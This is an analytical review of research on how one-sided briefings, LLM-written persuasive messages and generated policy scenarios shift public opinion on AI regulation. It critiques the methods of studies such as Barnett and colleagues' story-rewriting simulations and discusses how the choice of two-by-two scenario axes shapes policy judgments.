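The environment paragraphs greatly changed people's beliefs about AI's effect on the environment, but had much less influence on whether they wanted stricter environmental rules for AI companies. Brodeur and colleagues' abstract makes a stronger claim than their results support when it says that positive messages lowered support for regulation. The 4.2-point drop after positive messages was not statistically significant, and only the version that cited a news article produced a reliable drop, of 6.0 points.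 The 5.4-point rise after the negative paragraph passed a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction, but would narrowly fail the more common two-sided test.

In the *Science Communication* study, reading the risks article lowered support for further development of AI by 0.67 points on the seven-point scale, or about 0.4 standard deviations. This was more than three times its effect on the importance people gave to federal regulation. (The paper gives the same 0.67 for a separate question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, which may be a copying error.) A person's view of a rule probably depends on more than how serious the problem seems, such as whether they trust the government to enforce it.

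The experiment also had a flaw that could affect these numbers. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page, but they could not apply this filter to the control group. This difference may explain why the control group had 1,330 members and the two reading groups only 829 and 877. If impatient readers think differently about AI, part of the measured effect comes from removing them.

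In all three experiments, texts about AI's risks raised support for regulation or intervention more than texts about its benefits lowered it. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, 64% of the control group said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. They estimated that the share would be about 61% after the optimistic statement and 71% after the pessimistic one. The nine-point gap is large enough to matter to a minister, but a clear majority of both groups supported intervention, as in most of the polls on oversight.

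A text has the most influence on support for the policy it comes closest to describing. Brodeur and colleagues' positive paragraph, about energy use in buildings, raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, nearly four times its effect on support for regulation. Length may matter too. In Bingaman and colleagues (2021), which tested single-sentence messages, 59% of people supported developing AI after a positive sentence, 55% after a negative one and 58% after neither.

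### The effect of a balanced text

Consultation organisers try to write balanced briefings, but these can still shift opinion. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, more than half the effect of the pessimistic statement. One explanation is that people give more weight to a possible loss of jobs than to a possible gain. Another is that any politician who promises policies on AI makes intervention seem normal.

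Respondents next saw a list of nine specific policies, and their choices give the second explanation some support. Readers of each of the three statements, including the optimistic one, chose measures such as higher minimum wages or workplace training slightly more often than the control group. The optimistic statement made people less likely to want politicians to intervene in general, but a little more likely to pick particular interventions. A consultation could report either result, depending on whether it asked the general question or offered the list.

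The effects also differed by country. The balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 8.5 points in Italy, 2.8 in the United States and 0.3 in Germany. The pessimistic statement raised it by 10.8 points in Italy but by 2.7 in Germany. The gap of about eight points between Italy and Germany is wider than chance would normally produce, although Battiston and colleagues describe their findings as similar across the three countries. A briefing with almost no effect in one country may therefore have a noticeable effect in another.

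### How a definition of AI changes the conversation

The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that advises advocates on communication, ran its experiments with 7,867 American adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023. Each participant assigned to read a message saw one of 32 short texts, most of them about bias in AI, for at least 30 seconds. The institute converted participants' answers to a scale from 0 to 100. Several messages included a political demand, including one that "the government must implement AI regulations" in the public interest.

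The FrameWorks Institute begins its recommendations by defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and suggests adding that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In interviews and focus groups, some participants who had argued that AI could one day "take over" seemed reassured after reading that AI has no consciousness, and began to talk about it as a tool that people control. The institute counts this as progress because it wants the public to think about bias and corporate power instead of what it calls dystopian concerns.

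A consultation on advanced AI could not treat that definition as neutral, because it makes people worry less about a risk that many participants would be there to discuss. Whether AI is conscious has little bearing on whether people can control it, since a program without awareness can still do harm that its developers did not intend and cannot easily stop. The institute itself warns of a different side effect, that people may come to see AI as objective and free of error.

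The evidence behind the definition is mostly qualitative. In the pilot survey of 250 people, the FrameWorks Institute asked nine questions about AI, showed each person one of five similar definitions, and asked the nine questions again. Answers improved, and 21% said their understanding had changed. Because everyone read a definition, the institute could not tell how much of the improvement came from answering the same questions twice.

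The larger experiments did have control groups. Messages explaining that people are involved at every stage of AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4% to 6%. Comparing AI to an echo of society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI is harmful by 1.8%, or by 6.5% when the message also mentioned powerful people. The institute also asked about support for specific policies, but the graphs in its methods supplement show only beliefs about bias and human involvement. With 32 messages and at least five groups of questions, it made about 160 comparisons, about eight of which would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

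### Reminding people and informing them

A text can change an answer in two ways. People without a settled view base their answer on whatever comes to mind, and someone who has just read about unemployment will think of jobs before medical research. The text may also contain facts the reader did not know.

After respondents said whether politicians should intervene, Battiston and colleagues asked them to write down two reasons for their answer. Those who had read a pessimistic statement about AI were 12.1 percentage points more likely to mention job losses, and those who had read an optimistic one were 8.3 points more likely to use pro-market arguments. The statements had clearly made these considerations easier to recall, but the same pattern would appear if the pessimistic statement had convinced people for the first time that AI will destroy jobs.

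In a study by Battiston and colleagues, 24% of the control group chose the correct one of three explanations of how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, less than the third expected from random guessing. Brodeur and colleagues found that people who had read any of their paragraphs rated themselves about four to five points less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, on a 100-point scale. Perhaps the paragraphs made readers aware of a subject they had barely considered, in which case they may have learned only how little they knew about it.

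None of these designs can separate the effect of facts from the effect of emphasis, because the texts in each experiment differed in both. A better design would give every participant the same facts and vary only which ones come first or get the most space, so any difference in answers would come from emphasis. A ministry could also quiz participants on the facts afterwards and check whether participants who learned more also changed their views more.

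### Comparison with other framing experiments

Amsalem and Zoizner's meta-analysis found a medium-sized average effect on political attitudes, which by convention means about 0.5 standard deviations. The AI texts changed views on regulation by 0.05 to 0.14 standard deviations, less than the 0.2 or so considered small. Their effects on beliefs were closer to the meta-analysis's average. Brodeur and colleagues' paragraphs changed beliefs about the environment by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations, assuming answers about the environment varied about as much as answers about regulation.

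The pooled average covers many issues and kinds of attitude, so it is a poor guide to any one question about AI policy. A designer who used it to forecast the effect of a one-sided briefing would expect support for regulation to shift several times further than it did with these texts. Effects could be larger than the table suggests among careful readers. Battiston and colleagues tested respondents on the content of the statements, and the effects roughly doubled when they kept only the 8,846 people who made few mistakes. Citizens who spend a weekend reading a briefing may be more like that group than like the full sample, but opposing arguments from other participants would probably make the effects smaller.

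The AI experiments offer little evidence that such texts change behaviour. Battiston and colleagues invited respondents to support one of three petitions on Change.org. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one. The optimistic statement reduced that share by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced statement by 3.5. Only about 3% of the whole sample then signed a petition on the website, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read.

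### How long the effects last

Of the four teams, only Battiston and colleagues surveyed their respondents again. About two months after the first survey, they questioned 2,991 of them and found no differences between the groups in demand for intervention or support for any specific policy. They cite earlier research in which the effects of reminding people faded faster than the effects of informing them, and note that Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government happened between the two surveys.

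The follow-up was too small to show that the effects had disappeared entirely. If its respondents were spread evenly, each group had about 750 people, and chance alone could produce gaps of up to five percentage points. The optimistic statement's original effect of 2.6 points would have been undetectable even if it had lasted in full. The pessimistic statement's 6.7-point effect would probably have been detectable if it had lasted in full, but might not have been if it had shrunk by half.

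Consultations usually collect answers within minutes or days of participants reading the material. If opinions drift back over the following weeks, many participants will no longer hold the published view when ministers act on it. Asking a random part of the sample again two months later would show whether this had happened, if the sample is large enough.

### When a language model writes the text

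Researchers wrote most or all of the texts in these four projects. Battiston and colleagues used an LLM to sort respondents' written answers into categories. The evidence on AI-generated texts comes mainly from experiments on other policies, in which people or models wrote texts meant to persuade the reader.

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, in *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, ran experiments with 4,829 Americans. The experiments took place in late 2022 and used the early models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, according to the Stanford Department of Sociology. Respondents stated their support for a policy, read a short message written by a model or an ordinary person, and then restated their support, while control groups read an unrelated text. The generated messages changed opinions even on divisive policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. Walsh (2025), in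 *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, quotes Robb Willer, one of the researchers, who concluded that the generated messages were about as persuasive as the human ones.

Professional writers were not clearly more persuasive than AI models. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025) reports an experiment with 4,955 people in which GPT-4 wrote as a supporter of one party or the other, and its messages on American political issues rivalled those of human persuasion experts. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between models and people of 0.02 standard deviations, which is effectively zero. However, results varied a great deal between studies, and every comparison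 that used a single written text tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

Newer models may do better. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals by GPT-4.5 outperformed those by writers trained in behavioural science and those by ordinary people who were paid more for raising more money. In conversation, newer models have also beaten campaign advertisements (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*) and expert human persuaders (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). But a charity appeal is very different from a policy briefing. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) also gives a reason to expect smaller gains for single texts. Its researchers found that larger models seemed to be more persuasive because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, which leaves little room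 for improvement once a model can do both.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) makes the size of the effect easier to judge. Some of the British adults in the study read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, while others talked to the same model. Conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than its written message on a 100-point scale, which implies that the message moved opinion by about 7.2 points (2.94 ÷ 0.41). The same calculation gives 6.9 points for GPT-4.5, so the later model's written messages were no more persuasive.

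These figures measure the effects of models instructed to win an argument. A ministry would normally ask for a fair summary, and none of these studies compared balanced briefings written by a model with ones written by a civil servant. The best guess is that the two would have similar effects if they stressed the same considerations. In that case, a generated briefing could raise demand for intervention by a few points, as Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement did.

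## Scenarios that a language model writes and then rewrites to include a policy

The writer of a scenario that includes a new law has to decide what difference the law makes to the characters' lives. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) presents a method for assessing policies with such scenarios. GPT-4, then a leading language model, wrote short stories about harm from generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video). It then rewrote each story as though a particular law were in force, and people rated both versions. If people saw less harm in the rewritten stories, the researchers concluded that they considered the law effective.

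Their test case was Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires AI providers to mark generated content so that software can detect it. It also requires publishers to disclose that a text on a matter of public interest is AI-generated, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The stories take place in the United States in 2029. The researchers thought this was a reasonable setting for testing an EU law because bills proposed in Congress contained similar labelling ideas.

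### From a list of harms to 117 pairs of stories

The researchers began with harms that people had described in an earlier project led by Kieslich. In that project, a varied group of respondents wrote stories about generative AI in the news, and the researchers sorted the harms in them into 50 types under ten themes, such as labour, security and well-being.

The researchers first gave GPT-4 only the name of each theme and asked for ten stories about it. The results were repetitive. Nine of the ten well-being stories were about mental harm and none were about physical harm. All ten autonomy stories were about machines acting on their own, and none of the social cohesion stories included discrimination. They therefore named one of the 50 specific harms in each prompt.

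That prompt asked for a story of about 300 words showing the negative effects of AI in the news. It forbade solutions, closing analysis and characters who reflect on what has happened. A second prompt gave GPT-4 the full text of Article 50 and told it to rewrite the story "in light of the fact that" this legislation was now law. It repeated the prohibitions and also forbade comment on whether the legislation worked.

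GPT-4 wrote three pairs of stories for each of 50 harms, and two of the researchers checked whether each story showed the intended harm. The stories for 11 harms failed the check, including those for discrimination, physical harm and limits on freedom of expression. The researchers suspect that the model's content moderation interfered with the discrimination stories. This left 117 pairs covering 39 harms.

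The researchers then recruited 234 Americans through Prolific. Each person read three pairs of stories, and six people read each pair, half starting with the original and half with the rewritten version. After each story, they rated from 1 to 5 how severe the harm was, how plausible the story was, how many people such a harm could affect, and how much the risk fell on vulnerable groups in particular.

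One pair of scenarios is about errors in the news. Emily, a journalism graduate, works at an outlet where an AI called ODYSSEY writes the articles. ODYSSEY reports a thriving job market while her brother cannot find work, and she discovers that its training data is years out of date. In the rewritten version, the article carries an "AI-generated" label. Emily, like many others, "trusted news broadcasted under AI-generated tags" because she believed that a human had reviewed it. The errors remain, and she is as uneasy at the end as she was in the original.

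This is almost the opposite of what the law says. Article 50 exempts reviewed text from disclosure, so a label on a news article would more often mean that no editor had taken responsibility for it. A publisher could still label reviewed articles voluntarily, but a rater who believed the story would misunderstand the rule. The survey introduced the second story only as "a re-written version of the above scenario", so raters had no way to notice the mistake.

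### Which harms the policy appeared to reduce

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Original story | Rewritten story | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3.66 | 3.27 | −0.38 |
| Plausibility | 3.94 | 3.90 | −0.03 |
| Number of people affected | 3.79 | 3.56 | −0.23 |
| Specific to vulnerable groups | 3.06 | 2.93 | −0.13 |

The changes come from unrounded averages, so some differ by 0.01 from the gap between the columns. Severity fell the most, by about a third of a standard deviation.

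After the rewrite, severity fell by 0.72 points in stories about autonomy, 0.63 in those about labour, 0.56 in those about politics and 0.44 in those about well-being. The biggest drop, 0.89, was for legal rights, but that theme had only three pairs of stories left, all about copyright. Severity barely changed for education, social cohesion or security, and Barnett and colleagues suggest that those harms may need other policies. The severity of "media fatigue" rose by 0.22, though this could be chance. Barnett and colleagues find the rise intuitive, since a label is one more thing for a tired reader to process.

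### The story contains the answer

Experiments are needed to find out whether people notice labels, understand them and act on them. In this method, GPT-4 instead writes an answer into every story before a rater sees it.

In one original story, a reader called Mary feels trapped in highly partisan news. In the rewrite, the labels required by Article 50 lead her to question what she reads and look for human-written articles with opposing views, and she ends up in control of her own opinions. The story's average severity fell from 4.67 to 2.67. In another story, a fabricated scandal forces a candidate out of a race. In the rewrite, the article has a label and readers all pay attention to the fact-checkers. GPT-4 could just as easily have written that Mary ignores the label, which would have made the same law look useless.

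The raters correctly judged Mary's second story to be less severe than her first. But GPT-4 made up the milder outcome, so their ratings provide no evidence about whether the law would produce it. Asking about plausibility does not solve this problem. Raters found the stories with and without the law almost equally plausible, and they might well have felt the same about a third version in which the law failed.

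The prompts may also have affected the size of the change. GPT-4 had to show the effects of a law meant to reduce harm while avoiding "any possible resolutions to the harms", so how much things improved in each story depended on how it reconciled the two instructions. The prompt also asked for harms caused by AI, which gave GPT-4 no clear reason to include harms caused by the law, such as a small newspaper struggling to comply or a reader dismissing an accurate article because of its label.

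The study also had no control rewrite, so some of the 0.38-point fall may come from telling the model to rewrite a bleak story with a new law in it, whatever the law requires. The researchers could test this by asking for another rewrite with an irrelevant law, such as a change to parking rules. To measure steering, they could ask for one rewrite in which most readers heed the labels and one in which most ignore them, and show each to a random half of the raters. Both versions are defensible, so a large gap between the two groups would mean that the model's guess about readers produced most of the result.

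Barnett and colleagues say they measured perceptions, and they recommend the method for brainstorming, with policy experts checking whether the described effects are plausible. However, their abstract presents the method as a way to "evaluate the efficacy of a given piece of policy", so an official who reads only the abstract could easily mistake the ratings for a forecast.

### How much one detail can matter

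An experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) shows how much a single detail in a scenario can change people's support for an AI project. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed 825 American adults about AI systems that might have subjective experience, meaning that they could perceive things or feel pleasure and pain. Respondents imagined working at a technology company whose AI they believed to have such experiences, and said how much they supported the project. One version said the company had safeguards to protect the AI from painful experiences, another said it had none, and a control version did not mention safeguards.

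On a scale where 0 is neutral and negative numbers mean opposition, average support was about 0.25 with safeguards, 0.04 in the control version and −0.70 without safeguards. The average across all 703 respondents was −0.135. The gap between the versions with and without safeguards is about 0.7 standard deviations, at least five times the effect that the one-sided texts about AI had on views about regulation.

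Most of the 0.95-point gap between the versions with and without safeguards, 0.74 points, is between the control version and the one that says there are no safeguards. If the respondents were split evenly, chance could produce differences of up to about 0.24 points between two versions, so the 0.21-point gap between the control version and the one with safeguards may be due to chance. People who read nothing about safeguards answered much like people who were told about them. In the polls on data centres, by contrast, people who heard nothing about safety rules seemed to assume there would be none. A scenario writer therefore cannot predict what readers will assume about a detail the story leaves out.

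Protecting the AI changes the project itself, so this is not strictly a framing effect. The effect matters for generated scenarios because a prompt such as "write a story about a company that builds a conscious AI" does not specify whether the company protects the AI. The model may include safeguards in one draft and omit them from the next, and either draft would seem reasonable.

### Ranking thousands of policy combinations

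The 2024 method tested one law with human raters. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) extended the method to billions of possible policy packages by replacing most of the raters with a model. They studied three harms from AI in the news: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism.

For each harm they took three of GPT-4's 2024 stories. In an intermediate study, members of the public had read these stories and proposed remedies, each naming someone and what they should do, such as "News publishers should be transparent about any use of AI in stories". There were 31 proposals on manipulation, 16 on unemployment and 26 on sensationalism. A package can include or omit each proposal, so the 31 on manipulation alone allow 2³¹ packages, just over two billion.

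The researchers scored a package as follows:

Score = α × (reduction in harm) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support)

The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each part. OpenAI's o3-mini measures the reduction in harm by rewriting the three stories as if the package were law, then rating the severity of each version and the number of people affected. The fall in severity counts for 65% of this measure and the fall in the number of people affected for 35%. Cost is the sum of ratings from 1 to 3 for each proposal in the package. To calculate public support, the researchers multiply how strongly people agreed with each proposal (1 to 7) by the priority they gave it (1 to 3), then average the results across the package. They put the parts on a common scale before adding them up.

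Two billion packages were too many to score, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. For manipulation, it starts by scoring 201 random packages. Packages with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and the program usually swaps some proposals between two parents to make two new packages. It occasionally adds or drops a proposal at random, and it always keeps the three best packages. It stops when several generations pass without an improvement. This method finds good packages but may miss the best one.

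| Weighting | Average number of proposals chosen | Average fall in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |
| Harm and public support, no cost | 7 | 1.73 |
| Half harm, a quarter each for cost and support | 5 | 1.58 |
| All three equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| Half public support, a quarter each for harm and cost | 2 | 1.19 |

With equal weights, the recommended package for political manipulation contained only one rule, that technology companies should be transparent about data collection and usage. The harm-only setting produced packages of 7 to 15 proposals. Two thirds of all recommended packages were unique, and repeated runs with the same weights often produced different packages. Barnett and colleagues present this variety as a starting point for deliberation.

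### Where framing can enter the ranking

The 2024 stories influence the steps that follow. GPT-4's stories about labour were almost all about journalists, so readers of the unemployment stories proposed remedies for newsrooms, such as "News publishers should not replace journalists with AI." A ministry that used these proposals to plan for unemployment across the economy would find little about drivers or accountants.

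The rewriting step has the same weakness as before, as one published example shows. In the original story, a hostile actor floods a small city with AI-generated falsehoods, and a labourer considers drinking pesticide to lose weight after reading a fake article. The rewritten story adds eight new rules, but the fake article still appears. The hostile actor is gone without explanation, and the labourer merely finds such articles alluring. Some of the rules, such as one limiting the use of AI in politics, might have stopped the hostile actor, but the story does not show this happening.

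The table suggests that the rewriting itself makes the stories milder. One proposal, chosen with equal weights, reduced severity by 1.28 points, nearly three quarters of the reduction from eleven proposals. In 2024, human raters found that Article 50 reduced severity by 0.67 for stories about manipulation and 0.56 for stories about unemployment. Part of the difference may be that the search kept the packages with the mildest stories, and a package's stories can be mild because the model happened to write them that way, as well as because its rules would help.

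The instructions for rating the stories have o3-mini simulate five judges: a venture capitalist, a concerned citizen with children, a media manager, a foresight analyst and a professor of communication. They also include the line "subtle or ignored disclosures are weak mitigations", which answers one of the main questions about labelling laws and which a designer who believed in labels could have left out.

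Barnett and colleagues checked the model's ratings against human ratings. The original human raters hardly agreed with one another (their average reliability was 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement), so the researchers had 109 more people rate 18 stories. The model's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. Two of Anthropic's Claude models gave lower ratings overall but similar changes between versions of a story. These checks support the ratings of finished stories, but they don't test whether a real law would change events as the stories describe.

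The four researchers assigned the costs themselves, as stand-ins for an expert panel. A single vote of "nonviable" excluded a proposal, which removed nine of the public's 31 ideas on manipulation. One was that social media companies should label AI-generated posts, which they considered technically impossible. Their caution was often reasonable, because without costs, two thirds of the packages the search produced included at least one nonviable proposal. But a panel of engineers or campaigners might have vetoed different proposals.

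Even "equal" weights favour small packages, because the score adds up costs but averages public support. Transparency by news publishers has a public score of 19.74 out of 21 and a cost of 1. Teaching digital literacy in schools is nearly as popular, at 18.04, and costs 3. Adding it to the publishers' proposal raises the total cost to 4 and lowers the average support to 18.89. A popular proposal can therefore worsen two of the three parts of the score, and it improves the overall score only if the rewritten stories become much milder. The researchers chose averages so that the search would not simply select every proposal, but a minister who saw a one-rule package labelled "all factors equal" might think the public wanted only one rule.

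The method makes its weights explicit, and the researchers published their code and prompts, so critics can change a line and run it again. This is an advantage over an expert committee that weighs costs and public opinion in private. A run costs $60 to $180 and takes a couple of days, so a ministry could afford to repeat it with several versions of the judges' instructions.

### What models and people leave out

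People running a consultation can only ask about futures that somebody has imagined. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared the risks that models and people imagined for four uses of AI: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people seeking assisted dying with providers. The study used the Futures Wheel, an exercise in which participants repeatedly ask what would happen next. Six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, each with a different attitude to AI, worked through three rounds, and the researchers repeated this 30 times for each use. The researchers also gave the exercise to 42 experts and 42 members of the public, some of whom could ask an AI for help.

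Without AI help, experts listed 7 to 17 distinct risks per use and members of the public listed 14 to 20. The model averaged 27 per run for the toy and 47 for the griefbot, and its lists included more systemic risks, which could spread through society. Other experts rated the human lists as less original, but the risks in them as more likely and more severe.

A model sorted each risk into one category and classed none of those in the human lists as political or economic. The sorting may exaggerate the gap, since one member of the public wrote that "people could lose their jobs". The generated lists included almost nothing about the environment and, except for the assisted-dying app, at most one political risk per use. Seven specialists who reviewed the generated lists added 19 risks. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy about abuse and neither the school nor the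 police ever heard of it. Another feared that local governments might use the assisted-dying app to pressure vulnerable people.

The model also described risks in administrative language, such as "regulatory fragmentation", while members of the public wrote about losing touch with reality. A scenario built from the model's list would probably make readers think about institutions, while one built from the public's list would make them think about their own lives. Fröhling and colleagues did not test whether this difference changes policy preferences.

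These results may differ from those of the 2024 study, in which people's stories covered harms that GPT-4 missed, because the two studies were set up differently. The 50 types of harm in the 2024 study came from many people's stories combined, and GPT-4 had only a theme to work from. In the 2026 comparison, each person worked alone, and the model had an assigned attitude and a structured exercise. The range of a model's ideas therefore depends heavily on its instructions. In a pilot without assigned attitudes, over 90% of the consequences that GPT-4.1 mini listed in the final round were risks. With a mix of six attitudes, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", risks made up about 37% of the consequences for the toy and 53% for the griefbot. A designer can thus make AI's future look mostly harmful or fairly balanced through the choice of attitudes.

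### Letting participants write the futures

In PARTICIP-AI, a survey method that Jimin Mun and colleagues published in 2024, participants imagine their own scenarios. Each person thinks of a use for AI, describes the harms and benefits of developing it and of not developing it, and then decides whether it should be developed. In a study of 295 people, participants' expectations of what would happen without the technology helped to predict their decisions. A story that shows only the harm done by an AI system leaves out what would happen without it.

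PARTICIP-AI asks participants about uses of AI, but a ministry could adapt it to laws. Every participant would read the same opening, in which a newspaper publishes a false AI-written article, and would continue the story once with a labelling rule and once without. Organisers could then count how many people expected readers to ignore the labels. A single generated rewrite hides such differences in expectations because everyone reads the same guess by the model.

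Writing a story takes more effort than rating one, and participants working alone will probably miss some of the political and economic consequences that a model would list. Organisers could show them a generated list after they have written their own stories and let them revise. The shared opening would still frame the answers, since a story that begins with a false article makes people think about deception. But the opening is short enough for anyone to read and object to.

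## Choosing the two uncertainties that define a set of scenarios

Organisers who want people to think about more than one future often show them four scenarios. Planners usually write these with the two-by-two method. They choose two open questions about the future, called uncertainty axes, and write a story for each of the four combinations of extreme answers. According to *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), Pierre Wack created the method at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s, and consultants now use it by default.

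Companies use scenarios to prepare for surprises. In a consultation, participants read them and judge which policies they would want in each future. Adding a law to a scenario changes one thing about its world, but the choice of the two uncertainties determines which parts of the future participants think about at all.

### From ten drivers to four stories

The UK government's worksheet *Scenarios* (2024) describes a workshop lasting just over three hours. Participants start from a list of drivers, forces that could shape the future, such as the price of computing power or public trust in government. At an earlier workshop they rated each driver for importance and uncertainty, and kept those that were high on both. The worksheet recommends having at least ten.

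Small groups turn each driver into an axis by describing two opposite ways it could turn out. Everyone then votes for the most significant axes, and the facilitator draws the four boxes. The groups spend 15 minutes on each box, noting how work, education, politics and international relations would differ from today, and then name each future. Someone writes up the notes as stories afterwards.

Ten drivers allow 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and people who receive the finished stories see only one pair. The worksheet also suggests sorting the axes into two categories, such as technological and social, and choosing one from each. If five of the ten fall into each category, only 25 pairs remain. The 20 excluded pairs include every pair of social questions, such as who gains from AI and how well public institutions work.

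The ranking also depends on who does it. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) advises teams to treat a driver as certain if most members agree on how it will develop, and as uncertain if they disagree. Under this rule, a panel of engineers who all expect rapid AI progress would remove the speed of progress from the list of uncertainties, while a panel with divided opinions would keep it.

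The wording of the two ends of each axis can also rule out some scenarios. UNDP's example for AI runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption", which ties speed to fairness. None of the resulting scenarios could describe rapid adoption that leaves poor regions behind, or slow adoption that eventually reaches everyone. A participant who would accept slower progress in return for a fairer result has no scenario that reflects that preference. The UK worksheet has a similar problem in its pandemic example, where a short pandemic always comes with decisive responses and a fast vaccine.

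UNDP's four sample futures combine fast or slow technological adoption with high or low social cohesion. Fast adoption with high cohesion produces "a thriving, inclusive digital society". UNDP describes the two slow-adoption futures as "technologically stagnant" and "innovation-starved". The UK worksheet warns against giving positive names to futures one prefers and negative names to those one dislikes. Someone using UNDP's set to judge AI regulation would find no future in which slower adoption has any benefit.

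### One respondent, two sets of futures

An invented example shows how much the axes can matter. Ana is answering a consultation on a licensing rule for powerful AI models and a public-access programme that would give schools, clinics and small firms free use of AI. She scores each policy from 0 to 10 in each of four futures, and her opinions follow fixed rules.

Licensing starts at 5 points. Ana adds 2 if AI progress is fast, because mistakes would be harder to correct, and subtracts 2 if it is slow. She subtracts 1 if states are strong rivals, because foreign developers could ignore the licence, and adds 1 if rivalry is weak. She adds 1 if public institutions are strong enough to run the scheme and subtracts 1 if they are weak.

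Public access also starts at 5. Ana adds 2 if only a few people share the economic gains from AI, and subtracts 2 if the gains spread widely. Institutional strength counts the same as it does for licensing.

Where a story leaves something out, Ana has to assume an answer. She assumes that progress is slow, rivalry is weak, gains spread widely and institutions are strong.

| Axes | Future | Licensing rule | Public access |
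|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and rivalry | Fast progress, strong rivalry | 7 | 4 |
| | Fast progress, weak rivalry | 9 | 4 |
| | Slow progress, strong rivalry | 3 | 4 |
| | Slow progress, weak rivalry | 5 | 4 |
| | Average | 6 | 4 |
| Gains and institutions | Few people gain, strong institutions | 5 | 8 |
| | Few people gain, weak institutions | 3 | 6 |
| | Gains spread widely, strong institutions | 5 | 4 |
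| | Gains spread widely, weak institutions | 3 | 2 |
| | Average | 4 | 5 |

Licensing wins in the set about progress and rivalry, and public access wins in the set about gains and institutions. Ana's opinions are the same in both, and neither set contains a false sentence. If she scored all 16 combinations of the four uncertainties, both policies would average exactly 5.

The difference comes from what Ana assumes about details a story leaves out. The stories about progress and rivalry never mention institutions, so she pictures a competent regulator and gives licensing an extra point every time. They also never mention who gains, so she assumes that most people do and sees less need for public access. Another reader might assume the opposite. Dreksler and colleagues' experiment on AI safeguards suggests that a writer cannot easily predict what readers will assume about a missing detail.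 Organisers could ask participants what they pictured, or state the omitted conditions in every story, though the second option would make the stories longer.

### Why the axes affect judgments

Participants cannot weigh an uncertainty they do not think of. In *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) object to simplifying in this way, reviving the management theorist C. West Churchman's 1967 argument that anyone who solves one part of a tangled social problem and leaves the rest is morally wrong. They therefore want scenario exercises to include everyone affected, even those who are usually left out.

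Organisers simplify because people can only consider a few ideas at once. Sixteen stories about AI would exhaust most readers, and a reader who gives up after five also misses most of the uncertainties. Four stories are a reasonable compromise, but the organisers should publish what they left out.

Futuribles' *Scenario Building* makes a common claim about the two-by-two matrix, that it ensures a policy is robust in a range of environments. In Ana's example, licensing scores at least 3 in all four futures built from progress and rivalry, and a minister might call that robust. But her rules give licensing a score of 1 if only a few people gain, institutions are weak, progress is slow and rivalry is strong. The matrix doesn't test that combination because its axes cover only progress and rivalry.

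Four boxes of equal size also make the four futures look equally likely, and the averages in the table give each one a weight of 25%. Suppose Ana thinks fast progress has a 10% chance, strong rivalry has a 90% chance, and neither affects the other. Licensing then averages 3.6 and public access averages 4, so licensing no longer has the highest average. Rivalry and progress probably do affect each other, since competing governments may pay for faster development, and this would make some of the futures even more likely.

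Planners often leave out probabilities because they want companies to prepare for surprises, and a manager who reads that a future has a 5% chance may ignore it. That reasoning is weaker for a consultation that reports average support across the four futures, because an average requires a weight for each future. If participants do not state how likely they think each future is, the organisers have to choose the weights themselves, even if they weight all four equally.

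Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group thought the victory it had imagined was more likely than the other group did, according to results published in 1978.

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler published in 1994, offers a more general account. On this theory, people judge the probability of a description, not of the event itself. Each description has a degree of support, *s*, which reflects how much evidence comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A as against B is

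P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting a description into specific cases usually raises the total probability people assign to it, because the cases remind them of things they had overlooked. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated that 58% of deaths result from natural causes. When other students estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

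The same arithmetic applies to an AI scenario. Suppose "a serious AI accident" has a support of 2 and "no serious accident" has 8, so people put the chance of an accident at 20%. A story might then describe failures at a power station and a bank, with a support of 1.5 each. Support for an accident rises to 3, and its judged chance rises to 3 ÷ 11, or about 27%. Futures that nobody wrote about get no such increase in support.

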